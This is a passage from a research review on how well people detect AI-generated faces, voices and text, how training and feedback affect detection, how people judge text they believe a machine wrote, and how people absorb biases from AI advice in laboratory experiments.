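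Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that what a lesson covers affects how people judge real photographs. They catalogued the visible flaws in images from five generators and made two kinds of lesson, each consisting of a short video and practice questions with explained answers. A general lesson covered flaws from all five generators, while a specific one covered only flaws from the generator whose images the person would judge. Each of the 524 participants judged images from one generator before and after training.

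Trained people caught more generated faces in nine of the ten combinations of lesson and generator. Their accuracy on real photographs fell significantly in three, all after the general lesson. Guo and colleagues do not report d′, but they too included a side-by-side task, in which being more suspicious of every face does not improve accuracy. With StyleGAN3 faces, accuracy on that task rose from 67% to 89% after the specific lesson.

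Training can make people better at telling synthetic faces from real ones, but it often makes them more suspicious of all faces too. Whether they mistake more real photographs for fakes depends on how well the training matches the fakes they see. Someone who has learned a long list of possible flaws can find one in almost any real photograph.

### When the generator changes

Guo and colleagues' results for single images also bear on whether people trained to spot synthetic faces can still do so when the generator changes. The table gives overall accuracy across photographs and generated faces. GRAM-HD is a GAN from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a diffusion model from 2024. The GPT-5 images came from OpenAI's image generator in 2025.

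| Generator | General lesson: before | After | Specific lesson: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

People without training found the older StyleGAN faces hardest to detect. StyleGAN's mistakes were small and local, and some of the odd skin patterns in StyleGAN3 faces were visible only under magnification. Images from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 often looked too perfect, which people noticed unprompted.

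For Stable Diffusion faces, accuracy fell by almost 7 points after the general lesson and rose by 8 after the specific one. The tests before and after training used different images, so a change in difficulty could have affected either figure. It could not explain the gap between the lessons, because both groups saw the same images in each test. People who had learned to look for a wide range of flaws apparently began to find them in real photographs.

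This study did not measure transfer directly, because no participant trained on images from one generator and was then tested on images from another. The catalogue of flaws gives reason to doubt that much would carry over. Misshapen teeth appeared in more than a fifth of the StyleGAN3 images but in none from Stable Diffusion or GPT-5. Mismatched earrings were common in images from all three GANs and absent from the GPT-5 images. If Mara had learned from Gray's lesson to check for a middle tooth, that check would not help her once the fraudsters on her site switched to GPT-5.

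Synthetic faces are even harder to detect when they have no obvious flaws. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), a news release from the Australian National University, describes a later study in which Dunn and colleagues removed images with visible flaws and tested 36 super-recognizers and 89 other people. The other people scored just above chance, and the super-recognizers did only slightly better. Some ordinary participants outperformed super-recognizers.

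The remaining clue was that those faces looked too symmetrical and too average, and super-recognizers were more sensitive to it. This clue may not last either, because the Firefly faces looked slightly less average than the photographs. A viewer who had learned to distrust average faces would have rejected real faces instead of synthetic ones.

The skill seems to last. Five months after training, 342 of Guo and colleagues' participants returned, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of the 20 comparisons. The main follow-up test reused the images from the earlier one, so some people may have remembered them, but results were similar for new images from the same generator. People can evidently remember for months what to look for, which helps them as long as the generator keeps making the same mistakes.

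### From faces to voices

Fraudsters can copy voices as well as faces, so it would be useful if people who were good at spotting one kind of fake were also good at spotting the other. The participants who judged the Firefly faces also listened to 20 recordings of real speakers and 20 cloned voices. They found the voices much harder, classifying 54% correctly, with an average d′ of 0.20.

Skill with faces explained only about 2% of the differences in skill with voices, and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .053). The two skills could still share an underlying ability, because most people were close to chance on the voices and scores based on 40 recordings contain a good deal of luck, which would hide part of any real connection. But the connection would have to be considerably stronger than the measured one to be of much practical use.

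Different clues were also useful for faces and voices. People who said they relied more on the smoothness of the skin were more accurate with faces, while those who paid more attention to breathing were more accurate with voices. Learning to examine skin would not teach someone to recognise the breathing in a cloned voice. However, the experiment measured existing ability and did not test whether training with faces improves performance with voices.

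### Confidence without skill

Confidence carried over between faces and voices far more than skill did. People's confidence in judging one accounted for 66% of the variation in their confidence in judging the other. When judging faces, people were somewhat more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but their confidence in judging voices did not predict whether a particular answer was correct.

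Other studies seem to disagree about whether confident people are better at spotting fakes. Kim and Kim found that they were, with a correlation of 0.41 among people using mobile phones. Miller and colleagues found the reverse for generated faces, where viewers who mistook more of them for real were more confident. The difference probably comes from the images. Most of Kim and Kim's portraits had clues that led viewers to the right answer, so strong impressions tended to be correct. With Miller's faces, familiarity misled viewers, and those who felt it most strongly would have been both confident and wrong.

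This could also explain the overconfidence that Dunn and colleagues found. According to ANU, Amy Dawel, who worked on that study, believes that many people are confident they can spot synthetic faces because they have played with popular tools such as ChatGPT or DALL·E. These tools produce less realistic faces than the most advanced face generators do. People may have judged their ability correctly for the images they know and then assumed it extends to all others.

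Training can add to this confidence. After a lesson on a specific generator, Guo and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 3.78 out of 5, up from 3.41. The increase was justified, since most of them had improved. Five months later, those who returned were less confident again, although their accuracy had not significantly declined. The researchers did not ask how confident participants would be judging faces from a generator they had never studied.

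## Frequent users who recognise machine-written text

Most readers cannot tell machine-written self-descriptions in online profiles from those written by people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged such self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. A few people do far better. In 2025, three computer scientists found five readers who could usually recognize articles by ChatGPT and Claude without training or feedback on their answers.

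### Three hundred articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American, for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They had a language model write a counterpart to each article with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Freelancers then read the articles in batches of 60, half human-written and half machine-written, without seeing the titles or knowing that the articles came in pairs. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice.

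GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who did not use language models for writing, whom Russell and colleagues call nonexperts, caught 56.7% of them but also called about 52% of the human articles AI-generated. Five experts, who often used the models for writing or editing, caught 92.7% and misjudged about 4% of the human articles. These averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.1 for the nonexperts and 3.2 for the experts. The nonexperts were nearly as confident as the experts, at 4.03 compared with 4.39.

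The experts' score on this batch partly reflects how Russell and colleagues chose them. In a pilot, only one of five readers did well, a freelancer who edited AI text every day. The researchers then recruited ten more people who edited or wrote professionally and used language models frequently. Each began with five articles that had fooled most of the pilot readers. Five people passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full batch, the condition for joining the study, so six of the ten did not qualify. This selection suits the researchers' aim of finding the upper limit of human performance, but it does not measure how well a typical frequent user would do.

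The other four batches are a fairer test because nobody had to pass them to be included. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. In another, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1-pro a guide to the clues the experts used and told it to avoid them.

| AI articles written by | Hits, average expert | False alarms, average expert | Hits, Annotator 3 | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
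| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, avoiding known clues | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0 of 60 |

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Much of that accuracy came from voting. Individually, the experts were right about 91% of the time, and a majority vote of five independent readers with that accuracy would be wrong on only about two articles in 300. An editor or teacher working alone should expect to match a single expert rather than the panel.

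### Favoured words and tidy endings

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' explanations by the kinds of clue they mentioned. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations. The experts knew words that the models overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". Sentence structure came up in 36%, with clues such as the "not only … but also" construction and the habit of listing exactly three things. Experts also noticed quotations in which every speaker sounded the same, and vague, optimistic conclusions that repeated what the article had said.

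The nonexperts looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any unusual or fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts looked for specific words. The nonexperts expected human writing to be more grammatical, but the human articles contained more errors. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which is a serious mistake when judging newspaper articles.

Each expert had a different method. Only Annotator 1 noticed that the models kept inventing people with the same first names. Someone named Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Annotator 4 paid attention to how an article flowed and how specific its details were, while Annotator 5 asked whether the quotations sounded natural. Because they relied on different clues, they tended to make different mistakes, which makes a majority vote effective.

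Paraphrasing did not remove the clues. Experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. The instructions to avoid known clues worked better against favoured words, but other habits remained and the instructions may have added new ones. For example, experts noticed that the disguised articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

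### A clue that stopped working

Annotator 3 identified 28 of the 30 paraphrased articles and all 30 by Claude as AI-generated, but then only five of the 30 by o1-pro. This reader had come to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. Annotator 3 never mentioned formality when explaining decisions about the Claude and paraphrased articles, but did so in two thirds of the explanations for the o1-pro batch. In the final batch, the only article Annotator 3 labelled AI-generated was written by a journalist.

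A rule that helps a reader spot one model's text can make them less accurate than guessing on the next model's. Annotator 3 may not have changed between batches, since a fixed rule would produce the same collapse in accuracy once the articles changed. Without feedback, the annotator also had no way to discover the mistake.

Annotator 2, who had used only ChatGPT and relied heavily on words that AI models tend to favour, had a milder version of the problem. On the Claude batch, this reader's hit rate fell from 97% to 80% and the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. Three other experts who had never used Claude each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles, so readers who used a wider range of clues did not need to be familiar with the particular model.

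### Immediate feedback

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback could correct such mistakes. They gave GPT-4o the first part of a Czech text and asked it to continue in the same style. They then showed 254 native Czech speakers this continuation beside the real one, with about 100 words of each. Participants judged 17 pairs, drawn from many genres. Half were told the correct answer after each pair, and the others saw only their overall results at the end.

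Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The feedback group's odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group did not improve. As in the side-by-side tests with generated faces, greater suspicion cannot explain the gain, so people seem to have learned which differences mattered.

Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when the human text seemed easier. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three and a half, so the misconception had weakened but not disappeared. Several people in the group without feedback, but none in the feedback group, were consistently wrong, presumably because they kept following a bad rule.

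Feedback also recalibrated how people interpreted their own feeling of certainty. Average confidence was a little over 4 on a seven-point scale in both groups. But people without feedback were right less than half the time when they gave the highest rating, whereas people with feedback were most accurate at that rating.

Earlier training was less effective; *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work on GPT-3 in which it raised accuracy only to about 55%. That training took place before the test, while Milička and colleagues gave participants the answer after every pair and let them find their own clues. The languages and models also differed, so the comparison is loose. The experiment ended after one session with GPT-4o, so we don't know how long the Czech participants kept their new skill or whether it would work on text from another model.

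### Why frequent use helped some readers

Milička and colleagues also found that how often participants said they used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. The results in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) look more like Russell's. Nineteen language-technology researchers, covering nine languages, tried to identify AI text in their native language, and their average accuracy was 87.6%.

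| | Russell and colleagues | Milička and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5 editors and writers, selected for accuracy | 254 volunteers, mostly graduates | 19 researchers familiar with AI text |
| Texts | American articles of about 600–800 words | Czech passages of about 100 words | News, essays, tweets and others in nine languages |
| Task | One text at a time | Pairs | Mostly pairs |
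| Correct | 91% | 55% without feedback, 65% with it | 88% |

The type of use probably matters more than the amount. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day reads its answers for their content, while an editor who has to make its prose publishable must repeatedly notice and cut the same stale phrases. One of Russell's four nonexperts used language models daily, but not for writing, and did no better than the other three, though this is only one person. The Czech questionnaire covered only frequency of use, so it could not separate the two kinds.

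The texts also differed in length and in how they were generated. A 700-word article offers several times as many clues as a 100-word passage, including an ending, which the Czech passages lacked. The model that produced the Czech texts was continuing a human original, so it had an example of the style, while Russell's models started from a title and subtitle. Accuracy also varied greatly with the material in Wang and colleagues' study, where readers were right about almost every pair of Chinese essays but scored 50.1% on single Arabic tweets and 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia passages, which is no better than guessing. Some of the clues that helped them elsewhere, such as bullet points and Markdown symbols, may have been useful only because the human texts had lost their formatting during collection.

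When Wang's readers wrote new prompts asking the models for concrete details and less formulaic structure, their accuracy in recognising machine-written text fell to 72.5%.

None of these studies shows that using AI made anyone better at detecting AI text. People who are sensitive to style may become editors and also be good at spotting it, whether or not they have used ChatGPT. To settle this, researchers would have to test people, assign some of them to several months of editing AI text, and test them all again.

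### Readers and models in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Russell's test with skilled readers and the models of late 2026. Studies of human readers published that year mostly found low accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a German study in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, so their experience with academic writing helped them little. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts and could not tell which were AI-generated, even when the generator was a small open model.

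*Can Humans Tell?* also reports that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". But participants made only 2.2 judgements each on average, so this pattern depends on the few who judged many texts, and they may have been unusually keen.

Current models still have recognizable styles, at least to other models. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 971 of 973 texts. It was much less reliable with some models from other developers, and attributed nearly every text by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. The differences it picks up may be too slight or scattered for a person to notice, so its success does not mean that Russell's experts would still do well.

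The best-known clues will probably disappear first. According to Novaknown's *How to Tell AI Writing From Human Writing* (2026), developers train each new model to avoid the habits that people mock, so "delve" almost disappeared in 2025 and the em dash is following. People also use these words themselves. When Russell's experts mistook a human article for AI writing, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

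A clue that still works after the model changes may not work on every kind of text. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared human and AI versions of German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Ordinary features of wording and style distinguished the two in each collection, but a feature that indicated AI text in one could indicate human text in another. A reader who applied a single rule to all three could do better than chance on one collection and worse than chance on another, much as Annotator 3 did when the model changed.

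### Judging the text or its supposed author

Readers also judge writing differently when they suspect a machine wrote it. In *Bot or not*, co-authored by the psychologist Deena Weisberg, 1,498 adults read a story by a person or by ChatGPT. Regardless of who had written it, half were told that the author was human and half that it was ChatGPT. Participants rated the AI story as better and more absorbing than the human one, but they rated either story higher if they believed a human had written it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes the same reaction to stories that people had in fact written.

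On average, people rate writing slightly lower when they believe an AI wrote it or helped with it, and this effect seems robust. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found no meaningful effect for some kinds of creative writing. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, reports that the effect was consistent across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the writing seeming less authentic. For personal messages, assumed effort also matters. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes an experiment in which people who learned that a program had written a message thought the sender had made less effort. People who were told nothing assumed as much mental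 effort as those who knew that a human had written it.

In these experiments the label changed while the text stayed the same, so the lower ratings cannot reflect worse writing. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to separate the effect of knowing the source from the effect of the writing's quality. Wang and colleagues found that readers who could identify the human text usually preferred it, while readers who could not tended to prefer the machine's. They suggest that this reflects a bias towards fellow humans. But they also describe the Chinese essays that readers identified most easily as shallow and badly connected. Those readers may have disliked the essays for the same faults that made the text recognisable as machine-written.

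Recognising that a text is machine-written is only limited evidence about whether it is true. It can give readers a reason to check specific details, such as quotations. The models in Russell and colleagues' study had to include expert quotations while working from little more than a title, so the interviews were almost certainly invented, and a reader who recognised the source would have good reason to distrust them. But signs of machine writing, such as a favoured word or a cheerful ending, can appear in an accurate article as easily as in a false one. The study did not test whether its experts were better than other people at finding factual errors.

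Mistaken suspicion also harms people. If a teacher as good as Russell's average expert read 100 essays, ten of them AI-generated, she would flag about nine of those ten and about five of the 90 written by students. More than a third of the students she accused would be innocent. A teacher with the nonexperts' error rates would accuse about 47 honest students and catch only six AI essays. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost book deals, or had their books withdrawn from sale, after being accused of using AI.

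## Taking on the bias of a biased system

Russell's readers judged each article on their own, whereas Mara sees a program's verdict beside every portrait. If the program keeps making the same mistake, such as flagging older users as fake, she may start making it herself, even before she looks at the verdict. Psychologists in London and Spain have produced this effect in the laboratory, but it is less clear whether it changes what people see.

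### Sad faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments, which involved 1,401 participants in all. In the first, 50 people saw twelve faces at once for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people showed a small bias, answering "more sad" 53% of the time. The figure was 57% in the first quarter of the session, then fell to 52%.

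Glickman and Sharot used these people's answers to train a neural network that classifies images. On new arrays, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Fifty new participants then judged 150 arrays alone and 300 with the network. Each time they worked with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed, they changed 33% of their answers. In a separate experiment, people with no partner changed 4%.

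More importantly, people became more likely to answer "more sad" even before they saw the network's answer for an array. Working alone, they had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last. They could not have copied these answers, so they must have learned from the network's answers to earlier arrays. They never saw the correct answers, which might have shown them that the network was biased towards "sad".

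Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, in which small errors snowball into larger ones. But their experiment completed the loop only once, from people to a network and back to people. Showing that errors snowball would require training a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, and then repeating the process. Without AI, the original bias also shrank with practice, which would work against snowballing.

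### Why noisy labels enlarge a bias

Training adjusts a network so that its answers match the labels in its training data as often as possible. Suppose 53 out of 100 people call a mixed array sad and 47 call it happy. A network that always says "sad" matches 53% of the labels, while one that says "sad" only as often as people do matches 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47, or about 50.2%. Always giving the majority answer matches more labels, but it turns a 53% majority among people into 100% of the network's answers.

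This gain disappears when the labels are accurate, because the faces then determine the label and leaning towards "sad" only adds mistakes. Glickman and Sharot checked the explanation by training the same kind of network on four sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Labels that said "sad" | Network's "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 53% | 53% |
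| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random, but slightly more often "sad" | 50% | 53% | 100% |

Three of the sets had the same small bias, but the network enlarged it only when the labels were noisy. People's answers were noisy because the task was hard. They had only half a second to judge the average of twelve random faces, which is rarely far from the middle of the scale.

The amplification also depends on the network having to choose one answer. A system that reported a 53% chance of "sad", or answered "sad" at random 53% of the time, would pass the bias on without amplifying it.

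The biased network was more biased than the people who had supplied its labels, but it was also slightly more accurate, at 66% compared with 63%, so learning from it would not have been foolish. Glickman and Sharot similarly argue that adopting an AI's bias can be rational for people who believe the AI is better at the task.

### People in place of the network

To test whether people amplify bias in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people. These people studied 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged new arrays. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the first group's 53%. When another 50 participants worked with their answers, the share of "more sad" initial answers barely rose, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

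These human partners had little bias to pass on, so the result does not show that people resist other people's biases. Groups of people can amplify a bias under other conditions. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues gave people a motive to be biased and found that they made more biased decisions when they belonged to a social network.

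The London participants may have learned more from the network because its answers were different or because they thought more highly of an AI. Two more groups of 50 helped separate these explanations. One worked with the network but believed its answers came from a person, and the other worked with human answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers, in percentage points | Answers changed after disagreement |
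|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 | 11% |

People were two to three times as likely to change an answer when they believed their partner was an AI. The bias in their first answers depended more on the real source of the partner's answers than on what they believed it was. People who wrongly believed they were working with an AI changed their answers about as often as people who really were working with one, but picked up less than half as much bias. So how often people accept advice is a poor measure of how much they are learning from it.

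The network's answers were more biased and more consistent than people's. Either difference could have made its bias easier to learn, and the experiment did not vary the two separately.

### Three algorithms and a field of dots

In the second experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. After 30 trials alone, they worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct percentage. Another overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average. The third was off by about as much, but in both directions. The researchers had programmed every answer in advance, so none of the algorithms analysed the dots.

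After each estimate, participants decided how much weight their own answer and the algorithm's should have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's answer only after deciding, so they had to rely on their general impression of the algorithm. The table shows participants' own estimates, which they made before seeing the algorithm's.

| | Average bias to the right, in points | Average error, in points |
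|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 | 14.4 |

The biased algorithm shifted people's estimates by about 2 points, a twelfth of its own bias. The shift was too small to make the estimates less accurate overall. When 50 other people worked with only this algorithm for five blocks, their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about a point per block. Another 50 worked with only the accurate algorithm, and their average error fell by 3.6 points.

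The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates because it gave them ground-truth feedback after every trial, while the biased one gave them false feedback in the same form. People seem to learn from both in the same way, much as Go and chess players learn from stronger programs, and whether the learning helps depends on whether the answers are right.

Afterwards, people rated on a seven-point scale how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the biased one, and gave the biased and noisy ones similar ratings. But the biased algorithm had made people more biased by as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate, so Glickman and Sharot conclude that people did not notice how strongly the biased algorithm had affected them.

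Those two effects are different quantities, so they are hard to call equal. One comparison divides each person's added bias by their original bias, which was close to zero on average, so the result could be very unstable. The other ranks the algorithms' effects within each person and loses their absolute size. People may also have understood "influence" as the weight they had deliberately given an algorithm. Still, they rated the biased algorithm as no more influential than the noisy one, which had not measurably biased them, so they seem to have missed the biased algorithm's particular effect.

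### Who looks like a financial manager

In their third experiment, Glickman and Sharot used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 of the 100 images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44% of financial managers.

A hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three groups: White, Asian and Black. Half of the participants then saw the generated images of managers, three at a time for a second and a half, while the other half saw abstract patterns. When both groups repeated the task, those who had seen the managers chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%, while the control group's figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The changes differed by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval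 1 to 13).

The pictures affected people's choices, but not necessarily their beliefs about who manages money. Participants had just seen a hundred sets of pictures described as AI-generated images of financial managers. Some may have chosen the face that looked most like those pictures, or guessed what the researchers expected. The comparison with abstract patterns could not rule this out, because the patterns did not suggest any answer.

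Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a slightly different version of the task. A larger project on a related question, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), got a different result. Its three studies of a simulated image generator had 1,881 participants. The researchers controlled how many women and men appeared in the generator's pictures of occupations such as physicist. They then measured how closely participants linked brilliance with men, using an implicit association test, which infers mental associations from response speed.

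Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen that link compared with pictures of neutral objects such as DVDs, but pictures that went against the stereotype weakened it. The link was already fairly strong among people who saw only neutral objects, which may have left little room for stereotyped pictures to strengthen it. The test also does not measure deliberate choice among six faces, so the two findings can both be right. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that generative AI can strengthen gender stereotypes or, with suitable safeguards, reverse them.

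### Seeing differently or answering differently

According to Glickman and Sharot, working with an AI changes the processes behind people's perceptual judgements, which might mean that the faces came to look sadder. But they measured bias by the share of "more sad" answers, which would also rise if people needed less evidence to say "sad".

A change of criterion is enough to explain the result. If the participants who worked with the network were as good at the task as the first group, whose answers were 63% correct, then with a neutral criterion they would call about 63% of the sad arrays and 37% of the happy ones sad. Moving the criterion to about −0.3 while d′ stayed the same would raise these figures to 74% and 49%. The overall share of "more sad" answers would then be 61%, as in the last block, and accuracy would drop by only about a percentage point.

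A criterion can also shift because perception has changed, as Witt and colleagues showed with the Müller-Lyer illusion. An aftereffect is an unlikely cause here, because participants saw equal numbers of sad and happy arrays throughout and only the network's answers were skewed.

A simpler explanation is that people came to expect more sad arrays. If participants took the network's answers as roughly correct, they had reason to believe that about 65% of the arrays were sad, and to answer "sad" when they were unsure. Researchers often produce a response bias by leading people to expect one kind of stimulus more than another. In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, people identified letters, and 80% of the letters were consonants for some participants and vowels for others.

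A similar explanation may apply to the dots experiment. People who keep seeing answers higher than their own may recalibrate, learning to report a higher number for the same visual impression. Recalibration could also explain some of the improvement with the accurate algorithm.

Another design could test whether people see the dots differently. The algorithm could give inflated answers only for dots on the left of the screen. People would then see two fields of dots at once, one on each side, and say which had more dots moving right. Someone who had only learned to give higher numbers would have no reason to favor the left, while someone whose perception had changed on that side would choose it too often.

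### After the AI is switched off

Glickman and Sharot measured people's bias while the algorithms were still giving answers, and acknowledge that they do not know how long it lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) provides some earlier evidence. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Some had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark, and the others if most were light. The task was easy, and people working alone made few mistakes.

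A simulated AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always mislabelled. In the second of three experiments, 199 people judged 60 samples with or without the AI's advice, then 25 more without it. People with the advice misclassified 35% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because the people working alone show how well the others could have done without the AI. In the later samples, without the AI, people who had used it still misclassified 18% of samples of this kind, compared with 5% for those who had not.

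In the third experiment, the error rate hardly fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it afterwards. A second group worked alone first and made errors on only 7% of these samples, but their error rate rose to 37% once they used the AI. Practising alone had not protected them, and noticing the AI's errors did not protect participants either, since about 81% said they had seen it make mistakes.

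Vicente and Matute suggest that people who have relied on an AI may need time to start paying full attention again, or may have learned a new rule from its answers. The errors fit the second explanation better. Samples with 60% dark cells were just as close to the boundary as those with 40%, yet after the AI was switched off, people who had worked with it misclassified no more than 2% of the 60% samples. Inattention should have caused errors on both sides of the boundary. These people seem to have moved the boundary between positive and negative samples, or learned an exception for one kind of sample.

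People who had worked with the AI also repeated its mistake on samples it had never labelled. In the third experiment, when half of the cells were dark and half light, so that no answer was correct, they followed the direction of the AI's error in 3.7 cases out of five on average, compared with 2.7 for people who had not worked with it.

Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but they tested people only in the same session, on 25 or 40 further samples. These experiments don't show whether the bias would have lasted until the next day, or how quickly people would have lost it if they had learned the correct answers.

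### From scripted advice to real products

Scripted advice lets researchers control exactly what people learn from, but its errors are more uniform than those of most commercial systems. The biased dots algorithm always erred in the same direction, and the tissue program was always wrong about one kind of sample. The more varied mistakes of a commercial system should be harder to learn as a pattern, but also harder to notice. Laboratory participants also compared their own answers with the AI's dozens or hundreds of times in an hour. People at work may see the AI's answer before forming their own, but they may also use the system for years.

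The only finished product used in the London experiments was a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. Its output shows that a real generator can produce a lopsided mix of people, but a newer one might produce a different mix. There is a little evidence from professional work. In their later paper on warnings, Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. A case study of one group cannot establish that the model caused the change.

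No independent team appears to have published a replication of the sad-faces experiment. The tissue-sample experiments support its main idea, since a different team found that people pick up an AI's systematic error in another task. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, criticises the field for small samples, little preregistration and unshared data. The London and Spanish teams published their data, at least for the experiments of 2024 and 2026, and Vicente and Matute registered most of their plans in advance. But the London groups had only about 50 people each, which leaves the size of the effects uncertain.

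### Warnings and instructed distrust

If people pick up an AI's mistakes because they trust it too readily, a warning might protect them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with the same tissue task. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some read a more general reminder that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people made errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

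| Experiment and group | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Warnings roughly halved the errors in the second experiment, which gives the clearest support for using them. In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the period with the AI. They did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct", so the experiment does not show that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy.

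The third experiment repeated the second, but the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, unwarned people differed significantly from those who had never had it, but warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the inherited bias. However, the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was not significant, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest. In the first two experiments, warnings did not significantly change how people classified the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

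Warnings can also make people reject good advice. This would have been hard to see in the tissue task, because people classified most samples correctly whether or not they listened to the AI. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used harder tasks at Paderborn University and online. Their 131 participants classified either geometric shapes or real and AI-generated pictures, first alone and then, in a later session, with simulated AI advice. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and then returned to 90%.

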